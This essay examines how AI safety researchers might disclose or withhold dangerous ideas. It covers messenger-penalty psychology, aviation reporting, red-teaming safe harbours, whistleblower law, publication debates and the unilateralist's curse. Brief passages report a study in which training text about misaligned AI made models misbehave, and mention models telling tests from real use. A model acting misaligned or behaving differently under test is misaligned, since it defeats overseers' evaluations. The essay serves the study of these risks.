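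The coordinator was Connor Leahy, who founded Conjecture and led it at the time. He would therefore judge whether a leak was an honest mistake or deliberate, which was grounds for dismissal. The company promised to be especially lenient about mistakes in the policy's first months. If Leahy came under suspicion, the next person in a fixed order of succession would judge him, possibly with help from outside reviewers.

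Conjecture acknowledged that these restrictions would be hard on its staff. Many were young immigrants whose friends were mostly colleagues, and they would no longer be able to talk to those friends about their work. Two employees volunteered to listen to anyone who struggled with this. The company considered adding a trusted friend to some projects, who would know roughly what the work was about but not how it was done, though it didn't guarantee this. It also advised employees not to tell their romantic partners, because everyone would then have to trust their colleagues' partners as well as their own.

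It is unclear whether the policy is still in force. Conjecture planned to review it every quarter but does not appear to have publicly renewed or withdrawn it. Leahy stopped leading the company in 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a campaign group, so the policy's coordinator has probably changed. Anyone thinking of telling Conjecture about a dangerous idea should first ask who the coordinator is now and what rules they follow.

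## Evidence on whether punishment silences people who bring bad news

The evidence on the non-penalisation norm is indirect. Psychologists have measured how people treat someone who brings bad news, and hospitals and aviation authorities have tried not punishing staff who report mistakes. None of this research tested whether people disclose dangerous AI ideas more readily to a listener who has promised not to penalise them for it.

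Most of the evidence is about reporting a danger, such as a wrong dose or two aircraft passing too close. These reports become more useful as more people hear them, because more people can avoid the same mistake. When a researcher's idea is itself dangerous, such as a cheaper method of training AI, every extra listener adds to the risk. She may keep quiet for the same reasons as a nurse or a pilot, but a reporting system that suits them could be unsafe for reporting her idea.

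### Disliking the messenger

People tend to like someone less for bringing bad news, even if that person did nothing to cause it. John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, reported eleven experiments on this. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, and a colleague read the number out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than participants who won did.

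Other experiments asked people to imagine a situation. Warren (2019), in *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality*, describes one in which a nurse tells a patient whether a skin biopsy shows cancer and a second nurse books the next appointment. Bad news lowered the ratings of the first nurse only. In another experiment, an airline employee announces a three-hour delay. Participants liked the employee even less if a different plane had taken their flight's departure slot, which made the delay seem unfair.

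John and colleagues think people want to make sense of bad luck and do so partly by blaming whoever is closest to it. In one experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought the assistant who told them so had hoped they would lose, though she had no control over the headline. People disliked messengers less when they knew the messengers meant well.

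The experiments fit better when a researcher tells a blogger that his next post could help someone build dangerous AI than when she asks whether her own method is dangerous. A researcher asking about her own method invented it, unlike the person reading out the number, so a listener may have a reason to think less of her, and her news does him no harm. The blogger isn't expecting the news, won't like it, and may suspect the researcher of trying to hold back a rival, so she would do well to say early on why she is writing.

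However, the participants only gave ratings. They could not fire a messenger or exclude her from a workshop, and the experiments did not test whether being disliked made messengers less likely to speak up the next time.

### Silence without any threat

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people hold back bad news. While a participant worked on a task, an experimenter came in and said that another participant should phone home about either good or bad news. Participants were more willing to pass on the good news. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed the experiment to exclude other influences, including how the recipient had behaved earlier and any obvious reward or punishment. Rosen and Tesser named the result the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

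In a later set of experiments, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as though somebody had lost them, to see whether people who found them would send them on. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports that people sent on more postcards with good news than with bad, though only if the message was important, and not in Madrid. Finders had little reason to fear the recipient, who was a stranger and need never learn who had picked up the card.

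Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to share bad news. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) describes an experiment on 165 pairs of women, in which one woman gave the other good or bad news. The women took longer to deliver bad news than good news, to friends and strangers alike, which fitted the idea that people worry about how they will look. *It’s More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment with 309 participants, who were most reluctant to share bad news whether the recipient had contacted them face to face, by text or by email. These results better fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient.

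If people stay silent to protect their own image, a listener who wants them to speak up can promise not to think less of them. If they are protecting his feelings, declaring Crocker's rules would help more, because he would be telling them that he would rather be upset than uninformed. Neither step would have got the postcards mailed, so some people will probably stay silent despite both.

People may also expect a worse penalty than they would get, as in the research on negative secrets that McCombs described. *Let It Go*, by Kardas, Kumar and Epley, bases that finding on twelve experiments, some with imagined situations and others in the laboratory or in everyday settings. Messengers can be right that others will like them less but overestimate how much. If so, a listener could encourage people by describing, without names, how he treated the last ten who brought him bad news.

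### Nurses and drug errors

In the 1990s Edmondson, who later defined psychological safety, studied drug errors in eight hospital units. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, detected error rates were higher where staff thought more highly of their unit and its nurse manager. She had expected better-led units to make fewer errors. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

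Edmondson doubted that good managers caused mistakes. Adjusting for how sick the patients were made the link between good management and errors slightly stronger. A second researcher, who knew neither her results nor her hypotheses, then interviewed the nurses and watched them work. Some managers were punitive. Harvard Magazine quotes one nurse who had made a mistake as saying, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". Other managers discussed their own mistakes with staff. In the two units that reported the most errors, nurses said they were never afraid to tell the manager about a mistake because the drugs were so toxic.

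Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors depends both on how many mistakes people make and on how willing they are to report them. When mistakes have serious consequences, willingness may matter more. This reading is plausible, but eight units is a small sample, and nobody had assigned the managers at random. A conscientious manager might also find more errors by checking the charts more carefully.

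The study is a warning for people who offer to check drafts for dangerous ideas. If a checker receives twice as many alarming drafts this year as last year, he can't tell from the count whether writers have become more reckless or trust him more.

Fear of punishment isn't always the main obstacle. The Health Foundation, a British charity, cites an evaluation of the first two years of Denmark's system for reporting harm to patients. Doctors reported 85% of the adverse events they were involved in and nurses 89%, and very few staff held back for fear of sanctions. Denmark's law on reporting may have removed that fear, or the fear may never have been as common as people assumed.

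A nurse who reports an overdose gives her manager a chance to treat the patient, and nobody can do much harm with the information, so hospitals can welcome every extra report. Someone to whom AI safety researchers disclose dangerous ideas should hope that they will tell him and then as few others as possible, because others could misuse the ideas.

### Telling someone else's secret

The evidence so far is mostly about people who admit their own mistakes or carry a message. Einav Hart, a management researcher at George Mason University, and three colleagues studied people who reveal other people's secrets. They began with 332 posts from 2020 and 2021 on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. George Mason University reports that readers condemned people for telling a secret if the tellers seemed to owe more to the person it was about than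 to the person they told.

Hart and colleagues then asked 200 people about secrets they knew, ranging from affairs to crimes. Most had kept quiet, and their reasons seemed to have less to do with moral duty than with how others would judge them. Another 200 people read about an employee who notices a colleague leaving work early without permission and either tells the manager or says nothing. They thought the employee who told was more moral and honest, but they had a lower opinion of that employee overall. Across the studies, participants said they would keep quiet even though they believed telling was right.

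This experiment comes closer than the others to connecting an expected penalty with silence, although people do not always know their own reasons. It bears mainly on what the researcher's colleague does after she tells him about her training method. Other people will probably think worse of him if he passes it on, which gives her some protection. But the same disapproval could stop him from warning anyone that his employer is hiding a danger.

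Disapproval was milder when the person had a stronger duty to tell. An employee who warns of a serious danger may therefore face less disapproval than one who reports someone for going home early, though the fictional employee's secret was too trivial to show whether this is true.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this crash.

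The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had already tried immunity. From 1968 it promised not to punish pilots and controllers who reported that two aircraft had nearly collided, and FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the offer to the end of 1971. The agency let the promise lapse because later reports had only confirmed what it learned in the first year. According to the official chronology in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), it tried again in May 1975 with a programme for all kinds of hazards. The pilots' union was sceptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports. That August, the FAA agreed to let NASA do it.

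FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the system works.

1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA an account of what happened, on paper or online. The form includes a strip that identifies the sender.
2. NASA checks whether the account describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the sender's name still attached.
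3. NASA stamps the strip on every other report with the date, returns it to the sender as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
4. Its analysts delete anything else that could identify the sender or other people in the report. If the hazard is urgent, they then alert the FAA and anyone else who needs to know.
5. NASA publishes some of the reports in a public database and a monthly newsletter.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA who sent a report and not to use reports to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars the system's analysts and managers from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

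The immunity covers only penalties, and only under certain conditions. If a pilot strays into restricted airspace and reports it to NASA, but the FAA finds out from a controller, the FAA can still rule that he broke the regulations. It will not fine him or suspend his licence if he did it unintentionally, has no other violation on record in the previous five years, and sent his report within ten days of the mistake or of when he should have noticed it. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show he isn't competent to fly. Some air traffic controllers come under a separate programme.

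This waiver does not cover a pilot who entered the airspace on purpose, even if the pilot confesses. Conjecture's secrecy policy made a similar distinction between accidental and deliberate leaks.

People who share dangerous ideas can probably learn most from the pilots' demand for a third party. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the agency as saying that the FAA recognised its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. A senior AI researcher who hires staff and reviews grant applications has a similar problem, even if he is kind. People with an awkward question may prefer to ask someone who can't refuse them a job or a grant.

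The rest of the system is harder to copy. Once NASA has deleted a pilot's name, it can share his report with every airline. If a similar service deleted a researcher's name from a report on her training method, it would protect her, but the report would still describe a method that is dangerous to everybody else. The service would have to keep many of its reports secret, so outsiders would find it difficult to judge whether it was doing any good.

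### Why the number of reports proves little

The ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes early growth from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000, and NASA says the system now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots.

These figures show that people are willing to use the system, but they might have reported many of the same hazards without immunity. The ASRS has offered protection from the start, so there are no years without it for comparison. Air traffic has grown and NASA has added forms for new groups such as drone operators, which could also raise the number of reports. Many people who send reports have broken no rule and need no waiver, while others may write mainly to get one. NASA does not verify the reports, according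 to its *ASRS Database Online*, so 10,000 reports may not describe 10,000 real hazards.

Report counts have misled the FAA before. After most of its air traffic controllers lost their jobs in a 1981 strike, the agency often cited a fall in reports of near collisions as a sign that flying was as safe as ever. According to Moore's *Aviation Safety* (1987), a consumer group then found that many reports had never reached the FAA's database. Reports had been rising all along, and the agency raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. Moore added that reports seemed to rise with air traffic, and that safety specialists did not consider them a good measure of risk.

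A fall in the number of reports is just as hard to interpret. In 2025 the Air Charter Safety Foundation noticed a decline in reports to a separate programme for aviation staff. According to the aviation news service AIN (2025), the foundation considered explanations including the season, better training and safer flying. It also cautioned that fewer employees might be taking part.

Denmark offers a better comparison, because it changed its rules on a particular date. Before August 2001, the authorities could release pilots' reports to the press and prosecute pilots who had broken the law. A new act prohibited both. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to the UN's aviation agency, says that reports of operational problems rose by more than 75% over the next two years. The act also made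 it illegal not to report, so the increase may not be due to immunity alone.

*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* states that systems which have moved to confidentiality all show a huge increase in reports, and that most specialists blame fear of retribution for the earlier silence. Protection therefore probably helps, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the increase a listener could expect from only promising not to punish, without NASA's anonymity or a legal duty to report.

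### Safe harbours for people who test AI models

In AI, a comparable proposal covers outside researchers who look for faults in companies' models. Testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon requires asking it, which may break the company's terms of service, and the researcher could lose her account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to suspend the accounts of people who do such tests in good faith, and not to sue them if they follow rules for disclosing what they find.

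*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) went further. It proposed a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that would accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who reported them, and a way to pass reports between companies, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. Both papers are proposals, so neither shows how many more flaws people would report with this protection.

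A flaw report can itself be dangerous. If a researcher finds a question that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, her report would help the company fix the flaw, but it would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. She can limit the harm by telling the company first and giving it time to fix the flaw, as is customary in computer security. The independent researcher with the cheaper training method would get little from a safe harbour, since she hasn't tested any company's product or broken its terms.

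### Employees who warn about their own company

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance there, refused to sign. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

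The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using such agreements to suppress criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed.

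In their letter, the employees accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets. A company would call a cheaper way to train models a trade secret. The employees wanted to be free to say that their company was taking a dangerous risk, which they could often do without explaining how to build anything.

California has since enacted part of this in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. State law already protected employees who reported what they reasonably believed to be illegal, but a company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. As enacted, SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and protects their employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents.

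A protected employee can report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The company may not punish her or use a contract to silence her. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give her monthly updates on their response to her report.

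Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it covered employees and contractors, whether or not they worked on safety. It protected reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Workers could not sign these protections away.

Neither text was written for someone like the independent researcher, who works for no AI company and has no misconduct to report. Suppose instead she worked on a large developer's safety team and had good reason to think the company was about to use her training method in a way that could cause a catastrophe. SB 53 would protect her if she told the attorney general, but not if she posted the method on LessWrong to show everyone how worried they should be.

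## Arguments over publishing a dangerous idea

Suppose a researcher asks a colleague who is safe to consult whether her training method is dangerous, and he doesn't know. She still has to decide whether to publish it. Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at the AI safety organisation Orthogonal, would advise her not to. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), Leake argued that nearly every idea about AI could be an exfohazard, including most of what safety researchers post on LessWrong.

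1. Far more people are trying to make AI powerful than are trying to make it safe, and they have far more money and equipment.
2. An author can seldom tell whether an idea will do more for safety or for capability.
3. So publishing an idea will usually do more for capability.
4. Safety research has to succeed before capability research does, so publishing usually makes a catastrophe more likely.

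Leake had two further reasons to expect published ideas to help capabilities research more than safety research. She thought that a design for a safe AI was only a few changes away from an unsafe one, so people who copied it carelessly would end up with something dangerous. She also suspected that safety researchers reason better on average than capabilities researchers, and therefore need fewer ideas from outside.

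She accepted that her advice would leave many people with nobody to tell, since no private system for sharing such work existed. She suggested that anyone who struggled to keep an idea to themselves could stop thinking about AI and take up a video game. In the comments, she made an exception for research on which goals an AI should have, rather than how to make it pursue them. One reader expected even this research to help capability a little.

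### More builders than safety researchers

One commenter thought that the much larger size of the capability field, which hardly anyone disputed, was a reason to publish. Suppose there are ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, all equally good. If every safety researcher switched to capability work, capability research would have only a tenth more people, so ideas from safety papers should speed it up by even less. But if safety researchers stopped publishing, their own work might slow down by half.

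Leake answered that a single safety idea can contribute disproportionately to capabilities. Her example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI used it to turn a peculiar text predictor into a popular product. The commenter wasn't convinced by the example. The calculation is a good guide to the average safety paper, but the researcher's method might be an exception, since a company would value a fivefold saving far more than a typical interpretability paper.

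A researcher deciding whether to publish needs to estimate how much her method would speed up capability work and how much it would speed up safety work. The larger field doesn't necessarily gain more, because it may have been about to find the idea anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability researchers are 10 years from building a dangerous AI and safety researchers are 12 years from knowing how to control it. An idea that shortens both times by a tenth leaves 9 years and 10.8 years, so the dangerous AI still comes first. An idea that shortens the first time by a tenth and the second by a quarter leaves both at 9 years.

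### Whether authors can tell what an idea will do

Authors who can't tell whether an idea will help safety or capability research more also can't tell whether withholding it helps safety. Leake's case therefore depends on how often safety research advances capability, and several commenters thought it hardly ever did. One wrote that ideas are plentiful, but capability researchers don't know which ones work and ignore most of them unless strong experiments or a respected name back them up.

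Another commenter thought that few, if any, capability advances had come from safety research. The H3 paper's credit to Anthropic is a possible but weak counterexample. The commenter asked Leake for examples and suggested that, if she did not want to draw attention to them, she could say that she had some and let a trusted third party check. This seems a reasonable request, because otherwise nobody can test a claim that the evidence is too dangerous to show.

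The same commenter made an exception for someone who finds an inexpensive way to improve training and confirms it in small or medium-sized experiments, saying that person should think again before publishing. This describes the researcher almost exactly, so the commenter and Leake would give her similar advice about her method.

### What silence costs

An author who keeps an idea secret may never learn that it is wrong or already known. AI companies keep much of their work private, so outsiders easily overestimate how new their own ideas are, and they will go on doing so if they are too frightened to investigate them.

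Safety research may also need criticism more than capability research does. An engineer who changes a training method can see whether the model's error falls, but someone with a theory about how models might deceive people often has no such test and relies on colleagues to find any flaws.

Newcomers would lose the most from not publishing. One commenter asked how people could establish themselves as researchers if they never published. Another had been studying the basics of machine learning and posting about them, and thought this would help him and his readers make better decisions. Someone replied, urging him to keep working but to discuss the work only in private messages. That would be easier for somebody who already knew the experts. A promise like Gurkenglas's could give a newcomer one expert reader, but not a public record to show an employer.

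Leake replied that safety research would be harder without publication but not impossible. She thought it needed more time because its steps have to be done in order, so delaying capability research would be worth the added difficulty. That would be a good trade if not publishing delayed capability research a great deal, but it usually wouldn't if the commenter's ten-to-one calculation is roughly right.

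Small groups of researchers who trust each other could avoid some of these losses by criticising an idea among themselves and discussing its risks before releasing it more widely, as many safety organisations already do. But this doesn't help the researcher, who works alone.

### If others will find it anyway

Authors often defend publishing an idea by saying that it is already out there. Leake replied that a post that takes an idea from 85% out there to 87% still does some harm, because hardly anyone notices everything that could help them. Bostrom calls the risk of drawing attention to known ideas an attention hazard.

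Researchers also justify publishing a dangerous idea by saying that somebody else will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, would not accept this excuse. If ten teams each assume that one of the other nine will publish, all ten may publish something that each would rather have kept secret. A researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. That is a good way to choose a norm, but her field may not have adopted it. If another team is going to publish in six months, her silence can delay the harm by six months at most.

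The forum post *My Mental Model of Infohazards* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Leake's. It argues that anyone who suspects that somebody else knows a dangerous idea has a duty to broadcast it, after a responsible process with their local government. It starts from the old joke that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and infers that the number of people who know something is stable only at none, one or everybody. It adds that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works, so a secret shared by a few people is just a way for them to get ahead of the rest.

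The history of nuclear weapons counts against both assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) says that only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s. The United States first tested one in 1952, so the secret lasted about 25 years. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* concedes that a secret can last a long time without being permanent, and AI safety researchers might need only a few years. Common knowledge also doesn't always make people safer. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities, since there is no adequate defence against a nuclear bomb.

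One reader of the post rejected part of its reasoning but liked its conclusion. The reader distinguished information that reliably causes a catastrophe from information whose harm people can reduce, and thought that a person working alone could not tell which kind they had. Responsible disclosure therefore seemed better to the reader than telling nobody or everybody. But it requires finding an authority able to reduce the harm, and the reader doubted that such an authority would share the discloser's values.

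### Telling people what AI can already do

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, argued for openness about what existing AI systems can and can't do. He focused mainly on language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. He wanted researchers to share tests, results and descriptions of an agent's strengths and weaknesses, even if these revealed small design improvements.

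His main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company that thinks its model is weak won't guard it properly against theft, and may wrongly assume the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments seem to react mostly to what AI can already do. The people working hardest to speed up AI know its abilities from using it every day, so a public report mainly informs everybody else.

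Christiano granted that such reports would also attract investment and speed up AI, but argued that early investment uses up the easy improvements, leaving fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, by improving agents, would slow it down by half a day later. He also thought that an extra day later, when AI was more powerful and more people were working on the risks, was worth at least two days now. On those figures, the later delay would at least offset the initial speed-up, and better public understanding would be a further benefit. He put the benefits of sharing information about capabilities at 5 to 10 times the harms, which he called a wild guess.

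Leake thought, though she wasn't sure, that news of AI's power does more harm by attracting builders than good by alarming people. A single strong enough builder could kill everyone, and the alarmed people would struggle to stop every builder. If nobody told the public, she argued, the knowledge would stay mostly with people who had thought hard about AI and would be more likely to be careful with it. This argument was probably better before ChatGPT made AI's abilities famous in late 2022, because big technology companies no longer need a safety researcher to tell them that AI is powerful.

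Governments have since come to depend on the kind of information Christiano had in mind. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, and a network of state AI safety institutes agreed to share information about testing models' capabilities. Open Philanthropy notes that a promise to take precautions once AI reaches a certain level of capability depends on accurate tests of whether it has. This reliance on testing supports Christiano's claim about policy but doesn't show whether he was right about the harm from speeding up AI.

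His argument gives the researcher a reason to reveal that large savings in computing are possible, but not how to achieve them. For example, if her method works at scale, a developer could use 2 × 10²⁵ computing operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶, the threshold in SB 53, and the law might not apply. Regulators would want to know this, and she could warn them privately without explaining her method.

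### What models learn from public text

AI companies train language models on public text, so writing about how AI might misbehave could conceivably teach models to misbehave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varying how much of the training text discussed well-behaved and badly behaved AI.

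Tice and colleagues found that models behaved noticeably worse when their initial training included more artificial documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against what people want. Adding more documents about aligned AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The further training that companies usually give models to make them helpful and polite weakened these effects but did not remove them.

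This is good evidence that the text can cause the behaviour, because the researchers controlled the models' training data. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of any particular forum post. The models were small compared with those of leading companies, and the researchers raised the share of documents on one theme, while a single post would be a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. Test scores may also be a poor guide to how much harm a model would do in use.

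The experiment doesn't give people much reason to stop writing about dangerous AI, either. The fall from 45% to 9% came from adding text about AI that behaves well, which a company can do without asking anybody to keep quiet. The result matters more to someone describing how a model could deceive its testers than to the researcher, whose recipe for cheaper training doesn't portray AI as good or bad.

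### What publication adds for each side

Leake's critics often argued about what readers would do with an idea they couldn't have found themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a more orderly way to think about this. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI's critics argued, as people often do about software flaws, that secrecy was pointless and openness would help people prepare. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show how easy it was.

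Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have borrowed these arguments from computer security too readily. They compare how much publication would help attackers, who might use an idea to do harm, with how much it would help defenders, who might prevent the harm. An attacker gains nothing from publication if they would have discovered the idea anyway, or if they can't understand it or lack the means to use it. Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it.

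Defenders, too, benefit from publication only if they learn something new that they can use. How much it helps them depends on whether an effective defence exists, how many more people would work on one after reading about the problem, and how cheaply the defence could reach everyone who needs it.

Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers, because programmers can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to millions of computers overnight. Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Owners could fully protect themselves only by giving up master keys, which meant changing the locks by hand. Many misuses of AI are at least as hard to defend against. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people can't simply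 stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases.

They chose to leave out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so showing that publication would harm security doesn't settle whether to publish. They had deliberate misuse in mind, but they suggest that the same questions apply to careless use of a technology, which is closer to the researcher's worry. She is less afraid of criminals than of companies that would use her saving to build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it.

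To apply the framework to her method, suppose, with invented numbers, that three leading companies each have an 80% chance of finding it within a year, and six smaller companies each have a 20% chance. On average, publication gives the method to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 leading companies and 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 smaller ones that would not have found it. The smaller companies are in the Goldilocks zone. If 20 safety teams could use the method, and each has a 5% chance of finding it, publication gives it to an average of 20 × 0.95 = 19 teams that would not have found it.

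On security grounds, she should publish if the good from 19 extra safety teams outweighs the harm from 5.4 extra companies. This requires each extra company to do less than about 3.5 times as much harm as an extra safety team does good. A company that can suddenly train as though it had five times its budget may well do more harm than that.

She can also choose what to release. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a written insight is most useful to skilled readers, code to less skilled ones, and a finished model to people who can't afford to train one. The researcher could publish a few of her small trained models but not the method. Safety researchers could then study models whose workings are easier to read, and the models would probably reveal little about how cheaply she had trained them. She could also share the full method privately with five trusted teams. That would keep about a quarter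 of the benefit without giving the method to any company, as long as nobody leaked it.

### When any one of ten people can publish

Other people may already have found the researcher's method and decided to keep quiet. If so, her willingness to publish is a warning sign, because when several people can each act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

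Suppose an idea is harmful, and each of 10 well-meaning people has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that all 10 judge it correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%. With 20 people, the chance of publication is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In general, with N people and a chance p of error, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

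In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and he resolved to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists had noticed too. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether he was wrong to speak, but the case shows how much can follow from one person's decision to tell even a few people.

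The chance of error depends on how bad the idea is. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate is the idea's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the idea beneficial, and with four people there is about an even chance that at least one acts. People seldom make this mistake about an obviously terrible idea, so the curse matters most for ideas like the researcher's, where sensible people disagree.

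She can partly correct for this without talking to anyone. She should suppose that everyone else with the idea thinks it is too dangerous to publish, and ask whether she would still publish it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make people if good and bad ideas are equally common and everyone follows the same rule. With two people, each should act only if she estimates the value at more than 0.54. With four, the threshold is 1. If the researcher thinks her method is only mildly beneficial and suspects three others have found it, she should keep quiet.

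### Replacing separate judgements with a joint one

Asking someone else can reduce the risk further. Suppose all 10 people take the harmful idea to the same checker and follow his decision. Even if he is no better a judge than they are, and has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it safe, the chance of publication falls from 65% to 10% because it depends on one judgement instead of ten. The table also shows how often each arrangement would suppress a harmless idea if everyone had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous.

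| How 10 people decide | Chance that a harmful idea appears | Chance that a harmless idea is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 65% | Almost 0% |
| Each asks two friends of her own and follows the majority of the three | 25% | Almost 0% |
| All ask the same checker | 10% | 10% |
| All ask the same three checkers and follow the majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the 10 can forbid publication | Almost 0% | 65% |

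This only works if people dare to ask. If five of the ten decide alone because they fear the checker will hold the idea against them, the chance that a harmful idea is published rises back to 47%. A checker's promise not to penalise people for asking is therefore more valuable when several people have had the same idea.

The figures also assume that people make their mistakes independently, but safety researchers read the same forums and often share the same blind spots. In the extreme case, where all 10 are right or wrong together and their checker thinks just as they do, the chance of publication is 10% whether or not they consult him. The researcher would therefore learn more from a checker who disagrees with her about AI than from a close collaborator.

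Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing evidence and reasoning, but they see limits to this. The people who hold an idea may not know about each other, and they may still disagree after a full discussion. They may also disagree about whether to share the information, so the researcher has to weigh the value of each extra opinion against the chance of a leak.

Letting every objector forbid publication is the wrong way to avoid the curse, because it produces the same 65% error in the opposite direction, as the last row of the table shows. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any one of five permanent members can block a resolution that all the others support. In AI safety, some people think almost any research is dangerous, and a community that deferred to all of them would publish almost nothing.

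In September 2023 a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy tried to avoid both of these errors. She wanted to fund research that measured what language models could do, but expected it to speed up AI development. She asked 47 experienced people who worked on risks from AI whether the project would do more good than harm, mainly to find out whether most of them would want to stop it. She went ahead after 30 people replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative.

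One reader objected that an independent party should have run the survey, because the programme officer had a lot of influence over funding and the replies weren't anonymous. This is a good objection because people who vote on a dangerous idea need as much protection from penalties as people who ask about one. It is also hard to know what the 17 people who didn't reply thought.

### Who checks the committee

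Navaie proposed a more formal kind of joint judgement in July 2026, as part of a code of conduct for AI safety research. Under the code, a review committee must give written grounds for withholding anything, and a missing part of those grounds is reason enough to refuse the restriction.

Outsiders are the main check on the committee. They can see in its public log who signed, what categories of material the committee withheld, which level of openness it chose and when it will review the restriction. They can appeal if they think the restriction is too broad, the committee isn't independent enough, or the restriction has outlasted its review date. A second committee decides the appeal, and at least half of its members must be new to the case.

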